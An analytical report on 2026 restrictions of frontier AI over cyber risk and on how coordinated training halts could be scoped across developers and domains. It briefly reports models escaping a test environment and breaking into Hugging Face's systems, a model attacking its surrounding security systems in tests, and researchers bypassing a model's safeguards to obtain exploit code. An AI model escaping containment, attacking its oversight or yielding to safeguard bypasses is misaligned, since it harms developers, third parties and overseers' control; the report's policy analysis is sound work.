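Some developers, including OpenAI, set separate thresholds for the ability to speed up AI research, because a company whose models help build better ones could advance faster than anyone can respond. According to Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Anthropic says it will soon reach a threshold at which AI doubles the company's pace of progress. Whether a company reaches such a threshold depends on its staff and computing power as well as its models.

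METR examined Anthropic's progress with access to internal data. Its main estimate, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that research done by AI probably caused most of the increase.

That estimate doesn't establish that AI had doubled the pace. If AI caused just over half of the increase, progress without it would have run at almost 1.5 times the old rate, and AI's contribution would be

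2 / 1.5 ≈ 1.3

AI would account for a full doubling only if it caused the entire increase. Outsiders can't easily check where the true figure falls between 1.3 and 2. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot that gives a more direct measure. Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. METR assigned the models at random, so the model is a likely cause of the difference. But the pilot covered only one task, with an easily measured goal, and both models were Anthropic's.

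OpenAI publishes different measures. In September it said it had built an automated research intern. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes this as a system that can complete well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. It also reports that its research staff use 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. This ratio measures how much work the staff delegate, not how much faster the research goes.

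The agents still need a lot of help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. METR would not count a run as an autonomous success if someone stepped in to rescue it, so OpenAI's success rates and METR's horizons measure different things.

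Naam found that time horizons based on company data are much shorter than the benchmark trend predicts. Extrapolating from the ECI gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model at the start of September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate from its own research and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons would be about 12 and nine minutes. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam matches each company's data to that company's own model. Critics replied that some internal tasks may be impossible, that the ECI may be a poor basis for extrapolation, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies.

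The first two objections could shrink the gap considerably, but the third is hard to assess because Anthropic has not published comparable data. Ranking the companies on AI research would require an experiment like METR's pilot, testing each company's best internal model on the same tasks, since its researchers would use that model.

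## Restrictions in 2026 that a single domain set off

Concern about cybersecurity led to four notable restrictions on frontier AI in 2026. Only OpenAI's restriction on GPT-6 Astra is known to have stopped any training. The other three limited who could use a model or what researchers could study with it.

| | Who decided | Whose models | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | Anthropic's | Public release | About two months |
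| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | US Commerce Department | Anthropic's | Foreign access by law, all access in practice | 19 days for Fable 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, August | OpenAI | OpenAI's | Release, some training and some internal work | Several weeks |
| Cryptography, from October | The companies, reportedly at the government's request | Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's | One line of research | Reportedly still in force in early December |

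### The limited release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic chose the April limit itself. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reports that the company gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 organisations so they could check their own code and open-source software. Eleven of them, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, took part in Project Glasswing. Anthropic had never formally planned to offer this version to the public, and the April launch widened access from a smaller group that was already using it.

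Anthropic limited the model to chosen organisations because of concern about hacking, but the limit covered every use, so chemists and mathematicians elsewhere couldn't use it either. They got a model of that class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Fable 5 passed risky requests in biology and chemistry, as well as cybersecurity, to Opus 4.8, so its safeguards covered more domains than the concern that had delayed a public release.

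Anthropic's limit delayed public access to the best exploit skills, but it did not bind OpenAI. Within weeks, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 publicly available, and that model matched the early Mythos Preview on a simulated network. Machine Herald (2026) reports that on 7 May OpenAI also began giving vetted security teams GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained to be more permissive on security tasks. There is no sign that Anthropic slowed its training, and it had Mythos 5 ready by June.

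### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June restriction came from the government and was much more abrupt. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

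The letter cited two export-control powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

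It is doubtful that these powers cover an AI model that people use over the internet. The department had never treated a model itself as a controlled technology, and it had said in advisory opinions since 2009 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

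Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says their method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

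Anthropic then checked whether other models could do the same. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit code. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but if the result is correct, the Amazon report was a poor reason to restrict only Anthropic.

The underlying model's abilities without safeguards were a better reason for restrictions. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as more effective than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. A broader bypass of Fable 5's safeguards might have given the public that ability, although Anthropic said no tester had found one.

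Mythos 5 returned first, even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list had over 100 organisations. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that the department had evaluated the risk of diversion. Diversion is easier to control when a model has a short list of known customers than when anyone can sign up.

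The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic had already trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It may not have been decisive, since Anthropic says that the government's own testers at CAISI considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick also obtained promises that Anthropic would look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on future models, and that he kept the right to reimpose the controls.

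### The request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices wanted the model to go only to approved partners at first. A source told Axios that this was because it had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June and released the model to the public on 9 July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described the limited preview as voluntary.

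The government had now restricted two companies instead of one, and it considered their newest models similarly capable in cybersecurity. It treated them unequally, since Anthropic had to withdraw models that people were already using, while OpenAI delayed a launch by 13 days.

Politics may explain part of the difference. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove also cites a report that Anthropic resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before the order against Anthropic.

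Neither restriction halted training. The ban on Anthropic's foreign employees came closest, and it may have slowed research until Lutnick exempted them for Mythos 5 on 26 June. Any delay did not prevent Anthropic from releasing Opus 5 in July.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's restrictions that summer are the best available evidence about a training halt, although they were partial and had two causes. One was the July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then paused some frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved the isolation of its training systems and expanded monitoring. Astra had not been involved in the incident, so this pause was a response to a failure of control, not to a test of Astra's abilities.

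The other cause was a capability threshold. On 7 August OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model is Critical under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, if it can do either of the following:

- find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity and with no human help
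- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, when told only the general goal.

OpenAI then paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, which included isolated test environments and limited network access. It also delayed the model's release. Smaller-scale work continued under tighter controls, but OpenAI held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra. It restarted a large run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

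OpenAI restricted development as well as release because a model this good at hacking could also cause harm inside the company by taking unauthorised actions.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It also judged that its safeguards were now good enough for release, and it released Astra later that month. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard exploit tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

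These results are encouraging, but OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and decided what counted as good enough. Crossing the threshold led to a delay while the company built stronger safeguards, then to a release in which only a small group of testers initially got Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

Other developers continued to introduce models. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on the day OpenAI confirmed Astra's designation. OpenAI also kept expanding access to its less capable cyber models. Days after it announced Astra's delay, it gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it rated High. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that this model responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol.

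The pause was too short to show what a long halt would do to a developer's position. At the ECI's recent pace of 14 points a year, even a complete two-week stop would cost a leading developer only about half a point:

14 × 2 / 52 ≈ 0.5

This is much smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score. OpenAI stopped only part of its training and still took the lead in cybersecurity when Astra came out.

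### The pause in cryptography research

In the autumn, the concern was the mathematics of encryption, a narrow part of cybersecurity. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and "to a lesser extent Google" told the National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on it. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China might steal the results.

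The companies have not confirmed a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had reported these to the government and restricted access to the findings. Both companies were also adding safeguards to keep their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

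Early reports of the NSA's request named only OpenAI and Anthropic, but the agency probably asked Google too. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed sources who said all three companies had paused at the NSA's request. Google, whose DeepMind had published findings on older encryption, reportedly stopped in November. One of the sources said Anthropic had been waiting since October. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies complied. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters.

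If the sources are right, this was the only one of the four restrictions to cover several developers. It included Google, which had apparently made less progress than the other two, but not Chinese developers, over whom the NSA has no authority. One source said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

Two months would be about two-thirds of a 90-day lead. But the 90-day figure refers to AI models in general, and Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag in cybersecurity is at least twice as long. It is also unknown whether Chinese developers are working on the same mathematical problems.

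The NSA is considering longer-lasting rules. According to Geo News, AI company staff might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency might see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or how many companies they would cover. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how such work is done. Security expert Christopher Soghoian argued that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway.

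Nobody has reported that the NSA asked for a halt to training. The companies could therefore keep improving their models' general mathematical ability, which might make the models better at breaking codes while fewer researchers checked for it. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test cryptographic ability to learn what a model can do before they release it. A pause that covered those tests would make it harder to know when a model had become dangerous.

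### Whether anyone checked other developers and domains

Six days after the order against Anthropic, four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether the dangerous capability was unique to one developer and whether his department had tested all models to the same standard. In their letter, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked for the results of any such tests.

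According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House hearing in July that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, and that no other department had conducted a review or was required to. He named CAISI as the body that assesses models, which leaves open whether CAISI compared Fable 5 with its rivals before 12 June. The comparison that became public was Anthropic's, and it covered only the flaws in the Amazon report.

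Before the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, it had previewed the model's abilities and likened them to those of Mythos, so it did look at a second developer. In the cryptography case, three companies reported their own progress, which let the NSA compare them. A developer that had made similar progress but not reported it might not have received the request.

Other domains seem to have had little influence on the scope of any restriction. OpenAI's delay covered biological work even though Astra had a lower rating in biology. The June order took Fable 5 away from biologists and office workers because of a concern about hacking. Even after Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its new monitors might interrupt long-running tasks with no apparent connection to cybersecurity.

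The public record may omit other cases. VandeHei reports that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several without announcing it. Some of those decisions may have concerned biology or autonomy, or developers other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

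## What a halt triggered by one domain would catch and miss

In 2026, companies and governments decided case by case whom each restriction should cover. A rule written in advance would have to specify this before anyone knew which developer would cross a capability threshold first, or in which domain.

### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett proposed a general scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

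1. Testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Each time a model fails a set of evaluations, meaning that it shows a dangerous capability, its developer pauses certain research and development activities.
3. Other developers receive notice of the discovery and pause related activities.
4. Developers analyse the capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. They resume the paused activities only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

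Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Pausing could be voluntary, with public pressure as the only sanction, or developers could agree to pause under set conditions. A single auditor could test several developers' models, with all of them pausing if any model failed. Or the law could require both the evaluations and the pause. Competition law is a serious obstacle to the versions based on agreements, because rivals would be agreeing to stop work at the same time.

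The scope of the halt depends mostly on which activities count as related in the third step. If an OpenAI model failed an exploit-building test, Anthropic might have to stop only its training on exploits, all training of models with similar cyber scores, or all frontier training.

A developer also has to decide which of its own work to stop. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company did this in August, when it restricted work on Astra. Its strictest security rules covered all work on Astra and all cyber-related work on other models. New monitoring covered reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI therefore scoped one measure partly by domain and the other by general capability. It also prioritized moving safety and alignment research to the secured systems,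 so that this work could restart first. A halt across several companies could make the same distinctions.

### What developers have promised

Each developer's safety framework binds only that developer, so it doesn't settle which other companies should stop. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace.

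Anthropic's old promise to pause was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that an escape clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They thought Anthropic would probably never have paused, and came to see changing the promise as more honest than keeping one the company wouldn't follow. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

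Anthropic now commits to delaying development in two situations:

- It has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. Anthropic will then delay as needed until its own are at least as good.

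"Highly capable" means that a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Hazardous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity alone would therefore trigger neither commitment, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. The policy has no threshold for cybersecurity. The older version listed cyber operations only as a capability under assessment, and the February revision removed that listing.

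Other companies also keep discretion over their safety commitments. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.

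### Different thresholds for the same domain

A rule could start a halt whenever a developer's model crosses that developer's own cyber threshold, but companies define these thresholds very differently. The table summarises some of them, drawing mostly on a comparison by the Frontier Model Forum.

| | Threshold in cybersecurity |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Helps a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate exploits, beyond what public tools allow |
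| Google | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Breaks into a well-protected corporate network automatically, or finds and exploits critical unknown flaws before defenders can fix them |
| Microsoft, High | Gives a person of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks |
| OpenAI, High | Automates complete attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws |
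| Anthropic | None since February 2026 |

Amazon and Microsoft define their thresholds by how much a model helps a person, while Meta and OpenAI define theirs by what it can do by itself. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that companies have not agreed on what "significant" help means and have little agreement on what counts as a well-secured target.

Amazon's threshold also depends on what is already public. Suppose OpenAI releases a model that excels at exploits, and a month later Amazon finishes an equally good one. Amazon's model adds little to what people can already get, so it may not cross Amazon's threshold, though it would have a month earlier. A halt based on such thresholds might never apply to the second developer.

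Meta has used a similar comparison to justify a release. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a Meta coding model with three existing open-weight models, one of them also Meta's. Meta found that its model was generally no better than the others at hacking or hazardous biology, and concluded that releasing it would not add to existing risks. This reasoning can be reasonable for a single release, but if every company uses it, each release can raise the baseline for the next. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

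The same label can refer to different thresholds. Meta's CB1 covers medium-impact biological and chemical weapons in the hands of people with low or moderate skills, and its CB2 covers high-impact biological weapons in the hands of highly skilled people. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 distinguish known weapons from new ones. A developer told only that a rival's model had reached "CB2" wouldn't know what the model could do.

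Developers don't all track the same domains. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also includes harmful manipulation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers seven areas, each with a yellow line for early warning and a red line that requires a developer to suspend development, deployment or both. The laboratory tested 18 models in 2025 and found that none had crossed the yellow line in cybersecurity, but it couldn't rule out that most had crossed the one in biology and chemistry. Those models are now old, but the result shows that whether a rule takes effect can depend on which domain it covers.

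### Treaty proposals and general limits

Most treaty proposals set limits by computing power or overall risk instead of by domain. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Bilge would reserve models above 10²³ operations for a joint international laboratory and prohibit any above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Miotti and Wasil would start international control at 10²⁴. Cass-Beggs and others use levels of risk and would prohibit development above the highest level until adequate safeguards exist.

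*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes technical and legal mechanisms to block training runs above a computing limit worldwide. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) goes further and argues for a global halt on frontier development and deployment that might last decades. Because political support for a halt is lacking, it aims first to keep the option open by building the ability to monitor AI development and enforce restrictions.

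OpenAI proposed general limits of its own in November 2026. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. A week later, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

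None of these general measures would detect that a model had become dangerous in cybersecurity alone. But a rule could start the halt when a model crosses the threshold in one domain, then use a general measure to decide whom the halt covers. Computing power is the easiest to check, though it can miss gains made after pretraining. Kimi K3.1 Pro was much better at exploits than Kimi K3, but the two share the same base model, so a limit on pretraining compute would treat them alike.

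### Four scopes in an invented example

Suppose three developers have models of similar general capability. The table shows how many months of further training each would need to cross the threshold in each domain.

| | Cybersecurity | Biology | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Developer B | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Developer C | 9 | 1 | 10 |

A has just crossed the cyber threshold, which starts a six-month halt. A developer covered by the halt stops all training and makes no progress until it ends. If nobody stopped, there would be five more crossings in those six months: A in autonomy, B in all three domains, and C in biology. Four possible scopes give these results:

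| Who must stop | Developers stopped | Crossings during the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Only the developer that crossed | A | 4 (B in all three domains, C in biology) |
| Developers within three months of the cyber threshold | A and B | 1 (C in biology) |
| Developers of similar general capability | A, B and C | 0 |
| Developers within three months of any of the three thresholds | A, B and C | 0 |

Halting only A prevents one of the five crossings. Extending the halt to developers close to the cyber threshold also covers B. B must stop all training, so the halt prevents its crossings in biology and autonomy too. But C is nine months from the cyber threshold, so it keeps training and crosses the biology threshold a month later.

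The two broadest scopes both prevent every crossing, but the regulator can give C a different reason for stopping under each. Under a general halt, the regulator can tell C only that its model is about as capable overall as A's, and C can fairly object that its model is far from the cyber threshold. If the regulator has tested all three domains, it can tell C that C's model is one month from the biology threshold, so C knows which safeguards it must build before resuming.

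Now suppose that C is nine months from the biology threshold instead of one, and all the other numbers stay the same.

| Who must stop | Developers stopped | Crossings during the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Only the developer that crossed | A | 3 (B in all three domains) |
| Developers within three months of the cyber threshold | A and B | 0 |
| Developers of similar general capability | A, B and C | 0 |
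| Developers within three months of any of the three thresholds | A and B | 0 |

The general halt now delays C by six months and prevents nothing. The cyber-only scope does as well as testing all three domains, but only by luck. A regulator that tested only cybersecurity would get the same result for C in both versions, so it couldn't know whether letting C continue was safe.

A three-month margin is also too short for a six-month halt unless developers are retested during it. If C were five months from the biology threshold, it would not have to stop at the start but would cross the threshold before the halt ended. A second test after three months would show that C was two months away, in time to stop it. The margin must therefore be at least as long as the time between tests, plus an allowance for errors in the forecast.

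In the second version, the halt also changes the order of the developers, because C keeps training while A is halted. A's biology crossing moves from month 8 to month 14, so C crosses first, at month 9. C also catches up with A in autonomy at month 10. A would therefore have commercial reasons to oppose any rule that let C continue.

### Arguments for a broad halt

Supporters of a broad halt can point out that no set of tests covers every dangerous skill. Skills also carry over between domains. For example, a model that gets better at staying on task will probably improve at both attacking networks and carrying out long biology projects. Crossing a cybersecurity threshold may therefore signal abilities that nobody has measured yet. A broad halt also removes the competitive penalty for stopping, and that penalty was Anthropic's reason for withdrawing its promise.

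But similar general capability is weak evidence of similar danger. Although benchmark scores correlate across subjects, GPT-5.4 built more than four times as many exploits as Gemini 3.1 Pro despite having about the same coding score. A general halt would therefore sometimes stop companies like C for no benefit.

The reply is that a needless halt may do much less harm than a missed crossing. Let K be the cost of stopping C needlessly, L the harm done if C crosses a threshold during the halt, and p the chance that it would cross. Stopping C is worthwhile on average if

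p > K / L

If a missed crossing does ten times as much harm as a needless halt, the regulator should stop C whenever the chance of a crossing is above 10%. People who think AI could cause human extinction will consider L enormous and favour a broad halt even when p is tiny, while those who expect a crossing to lead to a few months of extra cyberattacks will require better evidence against C before stopping it. Much of the disagreement about scope therefore comes from different views of how bad a crossing would be.

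Broad halts could also become almost permanent. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, developers pause each time a model fails. In the first version of the example, the nine crossings fall on eight different dates within ten months of training. If each date started a six-month halt for everyone, those ten months of training would be interrupted by 48 months of halts. A rule could avoid this by halting everyone only for the first crossing in each domain and requiring later developers to show they have adopted the safeguards built during that halt. This would mean three halts totaling 18 months.

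Covering every developer is a harder problem. Estimates put open-weight models, many of them Chinese, about four to seven months behind the best closed ones. A six-month halt that bound only American companies could use up most or all of that lead. Supporters of a global halt accept this and therefore want an international agreement and the means to enforce it. Until one exists, a national government choosing a broad scope would have to weigh the threshold crossings it prevents at home against the time it gives developers abroad to catch up.

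### Arguments for halting only developers near the same threshold

A same-domain halt stops only the developers for which there is evidence of the danger that triggered it. Those developers also need to build similar safeguards, such as better isolation of test environments and filters for requests to write exploits. Regulators could defend such a halt in court more easily than one based on a general index, and companies outside it could continue to work on medicine or mathematics.

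The obvious problem is that a cyber test can't predict C crossing the biology threshold. Defenders of the narrower scope can answer that biology should have its own trigger. C would cross that threshold in month 1 and then have to stop, just as A did for cybersecurity. The biology trigger would catch C's model, but the halt would begin only after the model had reached the threshold.

This answer is convincing only if reaching the threshold is not yet a disaster. Stelling and colleagues recommend setting thresholds with a safety margin, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. If the biology threshold is well below the level needed to help with a real attack, stopping C on the day it crosses the threshold is soon enough. If the threshold is set at that level, the regulator has to stop C earlier, which requires testing C's biology capabilities before anything has gone wrong.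 A separate trigger in every domain therefore works well only if someone regularly tests every developer in every domain.

Targeted training creates another gap in the halt. C is nine months from the cyber threshold only if it goes on training as before, and it might need far less time if it switched its effort to exploits. Claude Opus 5 clearly trailed Anthropic's best cyber model at building exploits, but Opus 5.5 equalled that model two months later. Kimi K3.1 Pro far outperformed K3 after only three months. C would have a strong commercial reason to make the switch during the halt, since customers who wanted better security models couldn't get new ones from A or B.

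A regulator could let C continue on condition that it doesn't train for cybersecurity until the halt ends. This disrupts C less than stopping completely, and it rules out the quickest way for C to reach the threshold. C might still get better at hacking through ordinary coding work, but with nine months to go, it has more room to improve before reaching the threshold than B does.

### Arguments for restricting only training in the domain

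The mildest option is to stop training only on the dangerous skill. The example of Opus 5 suggests that a developer can partly hold back exploit-building while a model improves at everything else. This restriction would barely affect progress in medicine and mathematics, so companies would have less reason to resist it or to hide that a model had crossed the threshold.

In the first version of the example, however, a six-month ban on cyber training would at most keep B from crossing the cybersecurity threshold. A would still cross the threshold in autonomy, B in biology and autonomy, and C in biology.

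The results of Opus 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest that general coding practice teaches much of the same skill, so even B's crossing of the cyber threshold might still happen.

A temporary restriction only needs to cause a delay, but B is one month from the threshold, so the ban would have to hold it back by more than five months. The evidence for a delay that long is weak. On the Firefox test, Opus 5 was still behind Mythos Preview's result from three months earlier, but the lack of cyber training may not be the only reason.

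The restriction could work better in biology, where removing documents before pretraining has kept small models from learning hazardous facts. But a developer can't filter the data of a model it has already pretrained, so a restriction that began when A crossed the biology threshold would affect only the next generation of models, unless developers also removed hazardous knowledge from existing ones.

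Enforcement is difficult too. Finding and fixing a memory error is ordinary programming, but it is also good practice for writing exploits. An inspector would have to examine training data and practice tasks that companies keep secret, and decide which of them count as cybersecurity. It is much easier to verify that a whole training run has stopped. Under a partial restriction, someone also has to monitor the work that continues. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

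### What a rule would have to measure

To choose among these scopes, a regulator would first need a common threshold in each domain, based on what a model can do, not on what competitors have released. Every developer's best model would have to take the same tests, with refusals switched off and the same budget for tokens and tools. That includes unreleased models, because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it.

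Running such tests is cheap by the standards of frontier AI. At Mythos Preview's average cost of $204 an attempt, three attempts at each of ExploitBench's 41 flaws would cost about $25,000:

41 × 3 × $204 ≈ $25,000

Designing good tests takes much longer. AISI's hardest cyber range took five months to build, and OpenAI's models had solved it by December. Biology trials with people in laboratories are slower still. The Frontier Model Forum suggests reducing the burden by using computing power to select which models to examine, then checking whether each one's capability has materially changed from that of a reference model. This would spare small companies, but it could overlook a small model specialised in biology.

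The three-month margin requires frequent testing. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a full assessment every three months, but the company changed this to six months in 2024 because the shorter interval had pushed its teams to run tests often instead of improving them. Six months is too long for a three-month margin. A quick test between full assessments might be enough if it rarely misses a large jump in capability.

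Regulators would also need forecasts of when each developer will cross the threshold, with realistic error ranges. This is probably the weakest part of any such rule. Anthropic once required a sixfold safety buffer in its testing method, then dropped it because the science of evaluation couldn't support a precise figure. Anthropic also overestimated how long a rival would need to match Mythos Preview. A regulator relying on that forecast would have put OpenAI outside a three-month margin and let it cross during a six-month halt.

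A general halt requires a definition of similar capability, and measurements of capability are also uncertain. At a pace of 14 ECI points a year, three months of progress equals 3.5 points. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o3 is 3.2 points wide, so measurement error alone could determine whether a developer falls inside the limit.

To measure how far skills carry over between domains, researchers would have to train pairs of models that differ only in whether their training included the restricted domain. Moonshot did something close to this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but its exploit test is private. Similar experiments by several developers, with outside testers, would show how many months of delay a ban on cyber training is likely to produce.

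A different experiment could measure how quickly a weak developer might catch up. Testers could take C's model, train it on security tasks for two weeks with a fixed budget, and see how far it improved. Ordinary tests don't measure this. For example, Meta's coding model failed to take over any of ten practice machines, but Meta did not try training it to attack systems, so the result is little help in judging how fast it could learn. Testers would have to do this work under strict security, since they would be creating the capability they want to prevent.

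Developers should probably not do all this testing themselves. Williams and Freund point out that a company has a reason not to declare that it has crossed a threshold if doing so leads to costly safeguards or a pause. That reason is stronger when the halt covers only the company that crossed, since its rivals gain from its honesty. A broad halt reduces that problem, but a leader about to lose its position could then gain by announcing a crossing that stops everyone. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must provide safety arguments and whether those arguments are adequate. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* also calls for common measurements and a shared system for reporting incidents.

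Finally, the rule needs a default for developers whose models nobody has tested. If they may continue, a company can avoid a halt by refusing access to its models. Requiring them to stop until they have results in all three domains would give every company a reason to complete the tests before anyone crosses a threshold.
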